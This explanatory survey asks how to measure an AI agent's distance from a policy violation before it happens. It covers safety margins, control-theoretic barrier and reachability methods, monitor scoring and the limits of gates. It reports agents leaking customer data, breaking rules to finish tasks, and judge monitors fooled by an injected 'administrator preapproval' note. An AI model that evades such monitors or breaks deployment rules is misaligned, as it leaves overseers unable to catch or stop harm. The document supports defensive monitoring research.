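# Can an AI agent's distance from a policy violation be measured before it happens?

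## What "distance from a violation" could mean

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by taking actions, such as reading a file, calling a tool or sending a message, and uses the result of each action to choose the next. An action and its result make up a step. The full sequence of steps on one task is a trajectory, or run, and the steps completed by a given moment form a prefix. Companies that deploy agents give them rules, such as spending limits, approvals required before a payment, and lists of who may see what. These rules are the agent's policy, and a violation is the first step at which a run breaks it. The agent's supervisor would want a warning before that step, because afterwards the payment or email has already been sent.

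*SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes an assistant given a routine request to summarize customer feedback and share it with the team. The assistant searches the customer database, reads customers' emails, which contain personal details, saves the material to a working file, and then uses an external email service to send the team the raw customer data along with the summary. Suppose the policy forbids sending personal data through outside services. The assistant is allowed to search, read, save and send email, so a check that looked at one step at a time would probably pass all four, unless it compared the text of the email with the contents of the file. The leak results from the combination of steps and happens at the fourth, so any warning has to come from the first three.

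### Three distances

A safety margin is one way to express how close the assistant is to the leak. It is a number that is positive while the rule holds, zero at the boundary and negative once the agent has broken the rule. Some rules define this number directly. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent that may spend up to $100 at a time and $250 a day, and that makes three purchases of $90. Each purchase is within the $100 limit, but the daily margin falls from $250 to $160, then $70, then minus $20. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) uses a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The margin is the number of minutes left.

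The rule about personal data contains no such quantity, so somebody has to construct one. Dhodapkar and Pishori use an abstract state, a short list of facts that stands in for the whole history of the run: the most sensitive data the agent has touched, the most powerful tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve hand-written rules sort the 60 possible combinations into five levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. The number of levels left before "violated" can serve as a rough margin. This margin is only as good as the list of facts, and some of the facts may be missing from the prefix. In one case from *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), an agent reads a document meant for partners and then a confidential quarterly report, and sends an outside partner a summary of both, but nothing in the text of the documents shows who may see them.

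Distance could also mean the number of steps or seconds until the violation. Traffic engineers have a well-known version called time to collision, which *New Algorithms for Computing the Time-to-Collision in Freeway Traffic Simulation Models* traces to Hayward. It is the time two vehicles would take to collide if both kept their present speed and path. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres a second has a time to collision of four seconds. An agent has no present speed to extrapolate. If the violation comes at step t*, the distance at step t is t* − t, but nobody knows t* until the violation happens, and a harmless run has no t*.

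The remaining option is the violation probability within h steps, which is the chance, given the prefix, that the violation occurs in the next h steps. *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (Lin, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows how it relates to the step count. The paper's forecaster, built for chats in which a user gradually steers a model toward harmful output, gives a probability π(k) that the violation is exactly k turns away, for each k up to some limit, and puts the remaining probability on "later or never". The violation probability within h turns is then π(1) + π(2) + … + π(h). Suppose that after the assistant has saved its file, the forecast is 50% for the next step, 10% for the one after, and 40% for later or never. The violation probability within two steps is 60%, but the expected number of steps is undefined if any of that 40% stands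 for "never".

### Where the distances disagree

Two cars travelling nose to tail at the same speed have almost no gap and an infinite time to collision. *Vehicle Following Distance Violation Detection with City Surveillance Cameras* cites Vogel's finding that a short gap signals potential danger even when time to collision is undefined, and adds that legal following distances are rules about the gap. A tailgating driver may therefore already be in violation even when the time to collision is infinite.

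The email run produces the opposite pattern. Under Dhodapkar and Pishori's twelve rules, an agent that has read sensitive data is at the mild level, and it stays there after saving that data to an ordinary file. If it then irreversibly sends anything over the network, it goes directly to violated. If the opening search finds nothing sensitive, the four steps are rated safe, mild, mild and violated. The margin is still three levels one step before the leak.

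The same study contains a sharper disagreement between an agent's level and its chance of a violation. An agent at the mild level had a 46.3% chance of a violation within five steps, compared with 29.5% for an agent at the critical level. At each step, agents at the mild level went directly to a violation 13% of the time, whereas agents at the critical level mostly stayed at that level. The mix of tasks also matters. Mild states were disproportionately common in tasks that end with a message to somebody, and every run of the research and communication tasks in that experiment ended in a recorded violation.

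Two measurements can disagree just because they use different horizons. If the assistant has queued the raw data to be sent in twenty steps and will not touch the queue again, the probability of a violation is zero within five steps and nearly one within twenty-five.

So "the agent is close to a violation" is ambiguous unless it specifies which kind of distance is meant. For deciding whether to step in, the probability is usually the most useful of the three, because it accounts for what agents in this position tend to do. But it depends on a model of that behavior, which may be wrong, whereas a spending margin of $70 is correct whatever the agent does next. Control engineers can sometimes get both advantages, because when they know a system's dynamics they can compute which states it can reach.

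### What a warning has to do, and how to score it

Any distance measure is useful for prevention only if it moves before the violation, stays low on harmless runs of the same task, and leaves time to act. These requirements conflict. *StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) marks three points on every unsafe run in its training data: the first step at which the risk is visible, the step that breaks the policy, and the last step at which intervening still prevents the harm. It also warns against intervening too early. In its example, a monitor that intervened as soon as personal data appeared would block a report that the agent had permission to write. Similarly, the feedback assistant has to read customers' emails to summarize them, so reading them cannot by itself count as a warning sign. If the raw data first appears in the text of the outgoing message, the risk becomes visible at the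 same step that breaks the rule, and only a gate, which checks a proposed action just before the agent executes it, would still have time to stop it.

A small invented example illustrates the standard ways to score a monitor. Suppose the assistant does the feedback task ten times and leaks data in four runs. A monitor gives each run a score between 0 and 1 after every step and raises an alert the first time the score reaches 0.5.

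| Run | Outcome | Highest score | First alert | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | leak at step 7 | 0.90 | step 3 | 4 steps |
| B | leak at step 6 | 0.80 | step 5 | 1 step |
| C | leak at step 7 | 0.60 | step 7 | 0 steps |
| D | leak at step 5 | 0.30 | none | – |
| E | harmless | 0.70 | step 4 | – |
| F | harmless | 0.55 | step 6 | – |
| G | harmless | 0.40 | none | – |
| H | harmless | 0.20 | none | – |
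| I | harmless | 0.20 | none | – |
| J | harmless | 0.10 | none | – |

The base rate, the share of runs that end in a violation when nobody intervenes, is 4 in 10. Recall, the share of violating runs with an alert, is 3 of 4, or 75%. The false-alarm rate, the share of harmless runs with at least one alert, is 2 of 6, or 33%. Precision, the share of alerted runs that end in a violation, is 3 of 5, or 60%. The same monitor would have lower precision if the base rate were lower. Lead time is the number of steps between the first alert and the violation. Run C counts toward recall even though its alert came after the email was sent. If only alerts before the leak count, recall drops to 2 of 4. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would also catch run D but add a third false alarm.

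AUROC doesn't require a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen violating run has a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless run, with a tie counting as half. There are 4 × 6 = 24 possible pairs here, and the violating run scores higher in 20 of them, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

AUROC is the number researchers report most readily, but it leaves out two of the three requirements, including timing. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that fall into endless repetition, which is a fault in generated text rather than a violation of an agent's rules. Every looping response in the data ran on to the length limit, so a monitor that only flagged responses when they hit that limit reached an almost perfect AUROC, even though its flags came too late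 to warn anyone. The paper therefore fixes the threshold in advance, at a false-alarm rate the user can accept, and measures the time between the first alarm and the start of the loop.

A predictor can also have a high AUROC without separating harmless from harmful runs of the same task. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* with two programming tasks that one agent attempted ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that uses no information from the run itself, and scores every attempt by its task's failure rate, has an AUROC of 0.90 over the twenty runs. Among attempts at either task alone, all scores tie, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5. This within-task AUROC, which compares only good and bad runs of one task by one model, is the measure that matters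 for stopping a run in progress.

### Failing the task and breaking the rule

The programming example and many of the experiments on early warning are about failure, which means that a run does not achieve its goal. Failing is different from breaking a rule. The feedback assistant fails without leaking anything if it crashes before it writes the email, but it breaks the rule while succeeding at the task if it delivers an excellent summary with the raw records underneath.

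Both combinations are common in tests. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office software tasks, includes 165 tasks with explicit prohibitions. Agents failed 876 of 2,640 trials on these tasks, and in 644 of those failures they took no forbidden action. The benchmark counts every violation as a failure, so a perfect predictor of failure would flag all 232 trials with violations, but only about one in four of its alerts would be for a violation.

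Estimates of how often successful runs break rules vary widely, in large part because each team counted different things as rules. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) reports a violation in 1 of 152 successes on a set of simulated airline-service tasks, where a forbidden change to the database usually also spoils the final result, and in 71 of 570 successes on AgentDojo, where it often does not. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) checked five rules on simulated retail tasks and found violations in 21 of 265 successful runs. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) put the share at 27% to 78%, but they also counted false statements to the customer and used a language model as judge. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found at least one procedural violation in 48 of 58 runs with perfect scores, but one frequent type was writing to the user and calling a tool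 in the same message, which is much less serious than a data leak.

The most relevant test for the email example is *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea. Agents did ordinary office work, such as emailing a meeting recap to outside guests from notes that also mentioned suing those guests. In one set of 60 runs by one model, 23 were fully correct, 31 handled the data fully safely, and 10 were both. If correctness and safety were independent, we would expect about 12 runs to be both. The figure is crude because the runs pool six different scenarios, but it doesn't support using either measure as a proxy for the other.

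Predicted task failure would be a misleading stand-in for distance from a violation in some settings. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) contains 97 workplace scenarios in which the agent can finish the job only by breaking a rule. When the rule appeared in an internal document and the software kept pressing the agent to complete the task, twelve models broke it in 43.6% of runs on average. A good predictor of failure would give its most reassuring scores to the runs that were about to finish, even though finishing requires a violation.

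Researchers have still studied failure more, mostly for a practical reason. A benchmark has to grade the final result, so each run already has a label. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues could draw on public collections of 80,036 and 67,074 graded runs. Dhodapkar and Pishori had 357 runs, labeled largely by the names of the tools and the sensitivity of the files. Their labeling could not account for the body of an email, so a run in which an assistant sent a properly cleaned summary may have been labeled a leak. Better labels take more work. For *DreamGuard* (2026), a language model proposed the first hazardous step wherever reliable labels were missing, two people independently reviewed each proposal, and the team left runs without a clear boundary out of its timing results.

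A pass-or-fail grade also doesn't show when a run went wrong. Huang and colleagues train their monitor on such grades, and it estimates the chance that the run will end in failure within a given number of steps. It therefore measures distance to the end of the run, though the decisive mistake may have come much earlier. A violation happens at a specific point in the run, and for some rules a computer can find that point easily. Lee and colleagues detect every violation in code, using the tools' logs and the state of the server, because each of their rules protects a specific item that the agent must not touch.

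## Distances in control theory, where the dynamics are known

Control theory is the branch of engineering that deals with steering cars, aircraft, robots and other machines. Its methods describe a machine at one moment with a list of numbers, called the state, and use an equation, called a dynamical model, to calculate how the state changes under each available action. For a car driving toward a wall, the state is its distance from the wall and its speed, and the action is how hard the driver brakes.

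### The car and the wall

Whether the car can still avoid the wall depends on its speed as well as its distance. Suppose the wall is 30 m away and the brakes can slow the car by at most 8 m/s each second. A car braking at rate a from speed v needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. At 20 m/s that is 25 m, so a driver who brakes at once stops with 5 m to spare. At 25 m/s the car needs 39 m, so it hits the wall at about 12 m/s even if the driver brakes immediately.

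Time to collision is not a reliable guide here either. At 20 m/s, a time to collision of 1.5 seconds is enough, because the car is 30 m away and needs 25 m to stop. At 25 m/s, the same 1.5 seconds correspond to 37.5 m, but the car needs 39 m, so it can't stop in time.

A better margin is the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance. This margin is 5 m for the slower car and −9 m for the faster one. It reaches zero at the point of no return, where only full braking still avoids the wall. For a car 30 m away, the margin is zero at about 22 m/s. A warning after that point cannot prevent the crash, so the useful distance is the distance to the point of no return rather than to the wall.

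### Robustness: scoring a rule over time

Many rules concern a whole stretch of behavior, such as "always stay 2 m from the wall" or "eventually come to a stop". Temporal logic is a formal language for such rules, and it ordinarily evaluates them only as true or false. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, proposed a graded evaluation that gives a rule a number called its robustness.

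The calculation starts with the innermost parts of the rule, giving each basic condition a margin. For "at least 2 m from the wall", the margin is the distance in metres minus 2. For two conditions joined by "and", the robustness is the smaller of the two margins, and for "or" it is the larger. For "always", it is the smallest value over the period, and for "eventually" it is the largest. After the purchasing agent's second $90 purchase, the margin is $10 on single purchases and $70 on the daily total, so the robustness of the combined rule is 10. The third purchase lowers it to minus 20.

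A positive value guarantees that the behavior satisfied the rule and a negative value guarantees that it did not, as *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) states in a theorem. The size of the value is approximately how far one could perturb the recorded signal before the verdict changed, according to *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020). *Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications* (2021) designs controllers using a version measured in time, like the kitchen robot's remaining minutes.

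Robustness is easy to compute, but it doesn't account for dynamics. Under the rule "never touch the wall", both cars have a robustness of 30 m when the driver sees the wall, although one of them is certain to crash. Similarly, the purchasing agent's robustness of 10 is based on purchases it has already made, and doesn't show that another one like them will break the daily limit. To use robustness as a warning, an engineer has to compute it on a predicted future, which requires a model.

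### Barrier functions: how fast a margin may shrink

A control barrier function brings the dynamics in by limiting how fast the margin may fall. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, gave the modern form of the condition. Let h be the safety margin. At every moment the controller has to choose an action for which

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

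where α is a function that increases with h and equals zero when h is zero. The simplest choice is α(h) = γh, with γ a positive constant. The margin may then lose at most a fixed fraction of itself per second. A margin that starts at h₀ is still at least h₀e^(−γt) after t seconds, so it never reaches zero.

Some earlier versions required dh/dt ≥ 0 everywhere, so the margin could never shrink. Ames and colleagues considered this too restrictive, since a machine far from danger can safely move a little closer. They proved that their looser condition still keeps the machine in the safe region. Conversely, they proved that if a machine never leaves a closed and bounded safe region, then some α exists for which the condition holds.

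In the car example, let h be the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance, and set γ to 1 per second. The limit on how fast h may fall then tightens as h shrinks. At 20 m/s and 45 m from the wall, h is 20 m and may fall at up to 20 m/s, which is how fast it falls without braking, so the driver doesn't need to brake yet. At the same speed but 30 m from the wall, h is 5 m, and the driver must brake at 6 m/s² or more. When h reaches zero, the condition requires full braking, 8 m/s², which keeps h at zero until the car stops. In the system that Ames and colleagues built, the controller also has a goal, such as a cruising speed, and at each moment it solves a small optimization problem to get as close to that goal as the barrier condition permits.

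This works only if every state in the safe region has an available action that satisfies the condition, and an obvious margin may not meet this requirement. One of the paper's examples is a cruise control that must keep a gap of at least 1.8 seconds to the car ahead. The natural margin is the gap minus 1.8 times the speed, which is a valid barrier for a car with unlimited brakes. In simulation, the controlled car kept its distance but exceeded the usual comfort limits on acceleration and braking. For a car with limited brakes, Ames and colleagues had to derive new margins that include the room needed to slow down. Their margin for keeping a car in its lane uses the formula from the wall example. It is the distance to the edge of the lane minus v²/2a, where v is the sideways speed and a is the greatest sideways acceleration allowed.

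### Reachability: computing the point of no return

An engineer using a barrier function has to find a suitable h. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes one from the dynamical model. The founding paper is Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*.

The method starts from a function ℓ(x) that gives the distance from state x to failure, and is zero or negative once failure has occurred. For any starting state and any plan of action, the lowest value of ℓ along the resulting path shows how close that plan comes to failure. The value function takes the best plan:

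V(x) = max over plans of [ min over time of ℓ ].

For the car at 20 m/s, the best plan is to brake fully at once, and V is 5 m. For the car at 25 m/s, V is negative because every plan ends in the wall. The states with V at or below zero form the backward reachable tube. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) describes it as the set of states from which the system inevitably fails despite the best control. The tube's edge is the point of no return. The word "tube" means that failure counts at any time up to the horizon. A calculation based only on the final moment would miss a vehicle that drove into the forbidden region and out the other side.

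V is computed backward in time, because trying every plan from every state is infeasible. At the end of the horizon, V equals ℓ. One time step earlier, V at a state is the smaller of ℓ at that state and the largest V that the controller can reach next. Repeating this calculation spreads low values of V from the failure states to the states that lead to them.

Mitchell and colleagues also included an opponent. In their example, two aircraft must stay five miles apart. One tries to avoid a conflict and the other tries to cause one. The resulting tube extends many miles ahead of an aircraft but hardly at all behind it. The opponent can stand for wind, modelling errors or anything else the controller doesn't choose, as long as it has known limits. Where the method has to favor one side, it favors the opponent, so the tube is, if anything, too large. The right actions are guaranteed to avoid failure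 from any state outside the tube. Inside it, the worst disturbance can force a failure, but an ordinary one may not. V is therefore not the probability of a violation, because it doesn't account for how likely the worst case is.

This precision requires a lot of computation. The usual method stores V on a grid of states. With 100 points along each dimension, three dimensions need a million points and six need a trillion. In 2005 Mitchell and colleagues put the practical limit at four or five dimensions. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes ways to split some larger problems, including a ten-dimensional drone model, into smaller ones. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) still cites the computation required as the reason the classical method is confined to low-dimensional systems.

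### What a tool-using agent lacks

Barrier functions and reachability require a state, a dynamical model and a limit on how much can change in one step. Robustness doesn't require the dynamics, but Fainekos and Pappas assumed a meaningful distance between states.

Loosely speaking, an agent's state is everything in its context, plus the files, databases and inboxes it can affect. This state grows with every step and has no natural measure of distance. Two emails that differ by one character in the recipient's address are nearly identical as text, but one may go to a colleague and the other to a stranger.

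Only part of an AI agent's dynamical model is available. Anyone who can run the language model can find out what action it will propose next, or sample several possibilities. But nobody has an equation for what the agent's tool calls will return, such as what a customer will write or what a web page will contain. Control engineers handle unknown influences by assuming bounds on them, for instance that the car ahead cannot brake harder than some fraction of gravity. A tool result has no comparable bound. If an analyst assumed it could contain anything, the tube would probably cover nearly every state in which the agent still had a dangerous tool, so the alarm would never switch off.

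A margin gives warning only if the amount it can change per step is limited. A car 30 m from a wall must pass through 20 m and 10 m before it reaches the wall. An agent can skip the levels in between, as some of Dhodapkar and Pishori's did when they went straight from mild to violated. For a few rules, the change per step is limited. If a gate enforces the $100 limit on single purchases, an agent with its full daily budget of $250 needs at least three purchases to exceed that budget.

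An agent is also easier to stop than a car. A car travelling at 25 m/s cannot stop instantly, but an agent that has read the customers' emails can still decline to send them. The agent's point of no return, as a control engineer would define it, is therefore often the violating step itself. The supervisor worries that an agent that could still avoid the violation usually won't. That depends on the agent's behavior, and one way to assess it is to estimate from agent logs how runs in a similar position continued.

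### Latent reachability for text generation

Plain text generation comes closer to meeting these requirements than tool use does, because nothing outside the model intervenes between one token (a word or part of a word) and the next. Researchers have therefore tried to build control-theoretic margins for text generation first. They measured offensive or toxic text, not rule-breaking by agents.

Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, treat a language model writing a response as a dynamical system. The system's exact state would be all the model's stored computation on the text so far, which grows with each token. They instead use the model's activations at its twentieth layer for the latest token, a fixed-length list of numbers. They also assume that the model always picks the most likely next token, which makes the dynamics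 deterministic. This is a considerable simplification, because most deployed models sample their tokens at random.

They measure the distance to failure, ℓ, using a classifier of offensive language trained on about 58 million tweets. The formula is ℓ = 0.5 − c, where c is the classifier's probability that the text so far is offensive. They then train two versions of a small neural network to estimate V from the activations. The first uses the backward step described above, so the target for each token is very close to the smaller of the current ℓ and the network's own estimate of V at the next token. The second skips the recursion and uses the value of ℓ for the finished response as the target for every token. This makes it very similar to an ordinary probe, a small classifier trained on activations to predict an outcome.

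The paper first defines V with the best available intervention, as Mitchell and colleagues do, but the version it trains has no intervention. A value below zero is therefore a forecast that the model will produce offensive text if nobody intervenes. This is an important change from the control-theory definition, in which a value below zero means that no intervention can prevent the failure, but it is a sensible choice for a monitor.

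The training data were prompts from BeaverTails, a collection of prompts that invite harmful answers, with responses from five open models of 1.5 to 20 billion parameters. Karnik and Bansal tested the monitors on held-out BeaverTails prompts and on two other collections, RealToxicity and UltraSafety. They give separate figures for unsafe and safe responses by one of the models, Llama2-7b:

| Monitor | Unsafe responses flagged | Safe responses left alone |
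|---|---|---|
| Recursive version | 98% | 75% |
| Final-label version | 96% | 84% |
| SAP (earlier method) | 100% | under 1% |
| RE-Control (earlier method) | 0% | 100% |

Both new monitors are far better than the two earlier methods, which classified nearly every response the same way. But with safe and unsafe responses weighted equally, the final-label version is 90% accurate and the recursive version 87%, so the step borrowed from reachability did not improve accuracy in this comparison. The recursive monitor's 25% false-alarm rate is also hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that a harmful completion is "inevitable" once V falls to zero. Llama2-7b gave offensive responses to about 14% of the BeaverTails prompts. If the recursive monitor's error rates held on those prompts, about six in ten of its alerts would be false.

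The recursion may lead to earlier flags. Averaged over the datasets, the recursive version first flagged unsafe responses between the 7th and 12th token, depending on the model, and the final-label version between the 10th and 29th. Karnik and Bansal put the advance warning at 7 to 10 tokens on average. But their table records where the first flag came, not how many tokens later the offensive words appeared, so it does not give the lead time. Early first flags can also come from a monitor that is quick to flag everything.

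They also used V to steer the model. When the estimate falls below a threshold, the system tries small random changes to the activations and keeps the one with the highest V. On prompts that had led to offensive responses, the recursive version made between 54% (Falcon-7B) and 85% (Qwen2-1.5B) of the new responses inoffensive. For RE-Control, the better of the two earlier methods on most of the models, the range was 17% to 48%. These successes confirm that most of the flagged responses could still have been made inoffensive. The steered text did tend to stray further from the prompt, and one of the paper's examples includes a request to imagine being in the shoes of "a 5000mm snowstorm". Over all prompts, the gain depends on how often the model misbehaves without steering. In a single run, the share of safe responses rose from 90% to 96% for Llama2-7b, but only from 98.1% to 98.3% for gpt-oss-20b.

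### The barrier-Lyapunov text filter

In *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) instead keep the proof but use a much less realistic model. They build on a barrier-function filter by Silvestre, Abella and Tabuada, which nudges the internal representation of the first token so that the toxicity score of the last token stays below a threshold. The margin h is the threshold minus the score. Singh and colleagues object that the earlier filter only keeps h from going negative, so the score can stay just below the threshold, where a small error would push it over.

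Singh and colleagues address this with a barrier Lyapunov function, a penalty that grows without limit as h falls toward a chosen clearance ε. One version is log(h/(h − ε)). The filter picks the smallest nudge that limits this penalty and, whenever h drops below a target level set above ε, raises h again. They prove that h never falls below its starting value or the target level, whichever is lower. The proof assumes that the layers of the network form a continuous flow, that the toxicity score is smooth, that the nudges can be as large as necessary and that the filter applies them without interruption. It covers only regions of the state space where nudging the first token affects the score.

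Singh and colleagues tested the filter on a model with two tokens, each a point on a circle. The threshold was 0.5, the clearance ε was 0.1 and the target level was 0.3. In 150 trials, the new filter's median closest approach to the threshold was 0.34, compared with 0.08 for the earlier filter, and neither crossed it. The new filter used over fifty times as much control effort. In two of the 150 trials its distance from the threshold fell below ε, which the theorem rules out. Singh and colleagues think this is probably because the computer updates the nudge at intervals rather than continuously, but they haven't confirmed this. When they added an adversarial disturbance of size 0.1, the new filter lost its clearance in 42% of trials and crossed the threshold in 18%, while the earlier filter crossed it in 55%. They write that the experiments illustrate the theory and are not evidence about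 the safety of deployed language models.

### Whether a learned margin keeps the guarantee

The guarantee of a barrier function or a value function generally doesn't hold when a neural network learns the function from examples. The guarantee requires a correct dynamical model and an inequality that holds at every state, but a trained network satisfies the inequality only at most of the states it has seen and perhaps at many others. Bansal and colleagues noted in 2017 that researchers still had to work out what guarantees neural approximations could offer. They reported that conservative guarantees were possible in some cases, but the early results they reviewed were for systems of two and three dimensions, while a language model's activations have thousands.

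Singh and colleagues show that the guarantee would hold again if the learned score's error were bounded at every state. For example, if the learned score differs from the true one by at most 0.05 at every state, and a filter keeps the learned margin above 0.1, the true margin is at least 0.05. A test set cannot establish such a bound, because it gives only an error rate for responses like those in the test. Karnik and Bansal offer no such bound. Even a perfect bound would apply only to the classifier's score. If the tweet-trained classifier fails to recognize a cruel remark, that remark counts as safe in the training data, the value function and the reported results.

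A learned margin may still be a good forecast, but the evidence for trusting it has to come from its recall, false-alarm rate and lead time on held-out runs, as for any other monitor.

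## Which violations can be foreseen, and which rules need foresight

Many rules can be enforced without a forecast. If the feedback assistant must not email personal data to outsiders, a gate can refuse to send any email that contains such data, even if no one predicted the email. Whether this works depends on the logical form of the rule and on what the gate can recognize.

### Rules that a gate can enforce

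A rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it does so at a definite step, after which no continuation can satisfy the rule. The run up to and including that step is a bad prefix. "Never email personal data to an outsider" is a safety property because nothing the agent does later can unsend the email. "Confirm every payment eventually" is not a safety property because an agent that has paid without confirming may still confirm later, so no finite run is a bad prefix.

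Ray (2026) proves in *What Can Be Enforced?* that a gate can enforce a rule perfectly if and only if the rule is a safety property and a program can always determine whether the next action would complete a bad prefix. A perfect gate lets no violation through, whatever the agent proposes, and never blocks or alters an action in a run that obeys the rule. A narrower version of the theorem covers gates with limited memory, such as a few stored values and a running total for each recipient.

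One half of the proof constructs a gate that tracks the run so far and blocks any action that would complete a bad prefix, which is the only way to break a safety property. For the other half, suppose the rule is not a safety property. Then some run breaks it even though every prefix of that run could still have led to a compliant run. The gate must not block any step, since the agent might be on a compliant run, so it lets the whole run through. With the confirmation rule, the gate has to allow the payment because a confirmation may follow, and it cannot undo the payment if none does. A system that could hold each payment until the confirmation arrived could enforce the rule, but a gate has to allow or block each action immediately.

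Ray's running example is an assistant that sends emails and transfers money under three rules. The first caps the amount transferred to any recipient per day, and the gate enforces it by keeping a total for each recipient and refusing any transfer that would exceed the cap. The second forbids sending anything after the user has revoked access, so the gate only has to record whether that has happened. The third forbids emailing personal data to anyone who is not on an approved list. This is also a safety property, but the theorem applies to it only if something can correctly determine whether a text contains personal data.

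No forecast is needed if a gate can recognize the violation in the proposed action and refusing that action is enough to keep the rule. The purchasing agent with $70 left in its daily budget cannot overspend if a gate adds up its purchases and refuses any that would exceed the budget. This holds even if the agent is trying to overspend, a guarantee that no forecast of its behavior could provide.

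### When blocking the last step is not enough

In practice, the check often makes mistakes. Ray had 23 language-model judges score 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attackers' goals from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents encounter planted instructions. The judges' AUROCs ranged from 0.66 to 0.86. With the threshold set to keep misses to about 10% of violations, one judge, Gemma-2-9B, blocked 78% of the ordinary tasks. At 5%, every judge had to block everything, mostly because the sample was small. Each threshold was based on 17 or 18 violations, and the statistical method needs at least 19 to certify a 5% miss rate, however good the scores are. The judges also saw only a line of instructions, without the context a real gate would have. More worryingly, adding a 16-token note about "administrator preapproval" raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges tested.

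Misses also add up over a run. If a judge independently misses 5% of violating actions and an agent proposes ten of them, the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Ray shows that the available information limits how well any decision rule can trade off misses against false blocks, and that additional information can improve the best possible trade-off. Some of that information can come from earlier steps in the run. For example, a judge that can't classify an attachment reliably would do better with the information that the assistant had just saved raw customer records to a file. In this case, foresight helps the gate judge the final action even if nobody acts on the warning sooner.

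Some violations become unavoidable before they happen. Doing nothing is always a safe option for Ray's gate, but it can break other rules. The household robot, for example, may not leave a lit stove for more than ten minutes. If it walks for eight minutes to a garden shed, it needs eight more to get back, and a gate has no action to block at minute ten. The robot had to turn around by minute five. A gate can still enforce the rule by refusing steps that lead too far away, but it needs a model of how long the return takes, like the models used to compute backward reachable tubes.

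Harm can also build up gradually. A running total can track harm that is easy to count, such as money spent. Tracking is harder when an agent reveals one detail about a confidential client in each of twenty emails and the details together identify the client. No single email looks like a violation, so the gate has to check them all together. Even an exact gate may act too late to avoid waste. If the purchasing agent needs three $90 parts for one machine, a gate that blocks the third purchase keeps the agent within budget, but the agent has already spent $180 on parts that are useless without the third. A forecast at the first purchase could have prevented that waste.

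Finally, a person may need time to respond. A gate can often hold an action until somebody has reviewed it, which only causes a delay. But if the agent is repairing a live payment system, the delay may do as much damage as the mistake. In that case, an alert is useful only if it comes far enough ahead of the violation for the person to respond.

### Predictable and unpredictable violations

*Predictability of event occurrences in partially-observed discrete-event systems* (Genc and Lafortune, 2009) studies whether early warning is possible in principle for machines that move between states one event at a time, when an observer may see only some of the events. A fault is predictable if, at some point before each occurrence, the observer has seen enough to be certain that it will happen. *A unified concurrent-composition method to state/event inference and concealment in discrete-event systems*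 (2021) defines this formally: there is a number k such that every run ending in the fault has an earlier, fault-free prefix where, after any fault-free run that looks the same to the observer, every continuation longer than k events contains the fault.

Two small invented automata show the difference. In the first, the assistant can take only these two paths:

- read → summarize → send summary (harmless)
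- read → export → attach → send raw data (violation)

After "read", either outcome is possible. After "read, export", the violation always follows two steps later. A monitor that raises an alert at "export" catches every violation with a lead time of two steps and never raises a false alarm. The second automaton also has two paths:

- read → save → draft → send summary (harmless)
- read → save → draft → send raw data (violation)

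Every prefix that comes before the violation also begins a harmless run. Any alert before the last step therefore goes off on all runs or on none, so the violation can't be predicted. It is still easy to prevent, because a gate that detects raw data in the outgoing email blocks every violation and no harmless run.

"Certain" here means that the agent always goes on to the violation if nobody intervenes. The warning is useful because somebody outside the model can still stop it. Predictability also depends on what the monitor can observe. If the log in the first automaton records both "summarize" and "export" as "write file", the two paths look the same until "attach", and the lead time falls to one step. The second automaton might become predictable if the monitor could read the draft, or the model's activations while it was writing.

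Later work extended the definition in ways that matter for agents. Cassez and Grastien (2013), in *Predictability of event occurrences in timed systems*, added a minimum delay between the prediction and the event, which could represent the time a person needs to respond. *Predictability of Sequence Patterns in Discrete Event Systems* covers patterns of several events, such as reading customer data and then emailing an outsider, and gives a predictability test that runs in time polynomial in the number of states.

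### Prediction with error rates

A language model might do something else at almost any step, so we can't expect to predict its violations with certainty. *Stochastic Failure Prognosability of Discrete Event Systems* (Chen and Kumar, 2015) handles this kind of uncertainty by giving each transition a probability. Its predictor calculates the chance, given everything observed so far, that the run will never reach a fault, and raises an alert when that chance falls to a threshold ρ or below. A miss is a fault without a sufficiently early alert, and a false alarm is an alert on a run that can no longer reach a fault.

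They call a system m-step prognosable if, for any ρ above zero, the chance of never failing falls to ρ or below at least m steps before the failure, on all failing runs except a set whose total probability can be made as small as desired. They proved that a predictor can meet any false-alarm and miss rates above zero exactly when the system satisfies this condition. Otherwise, some combinations of error rates cannot be achieved with any threshold.

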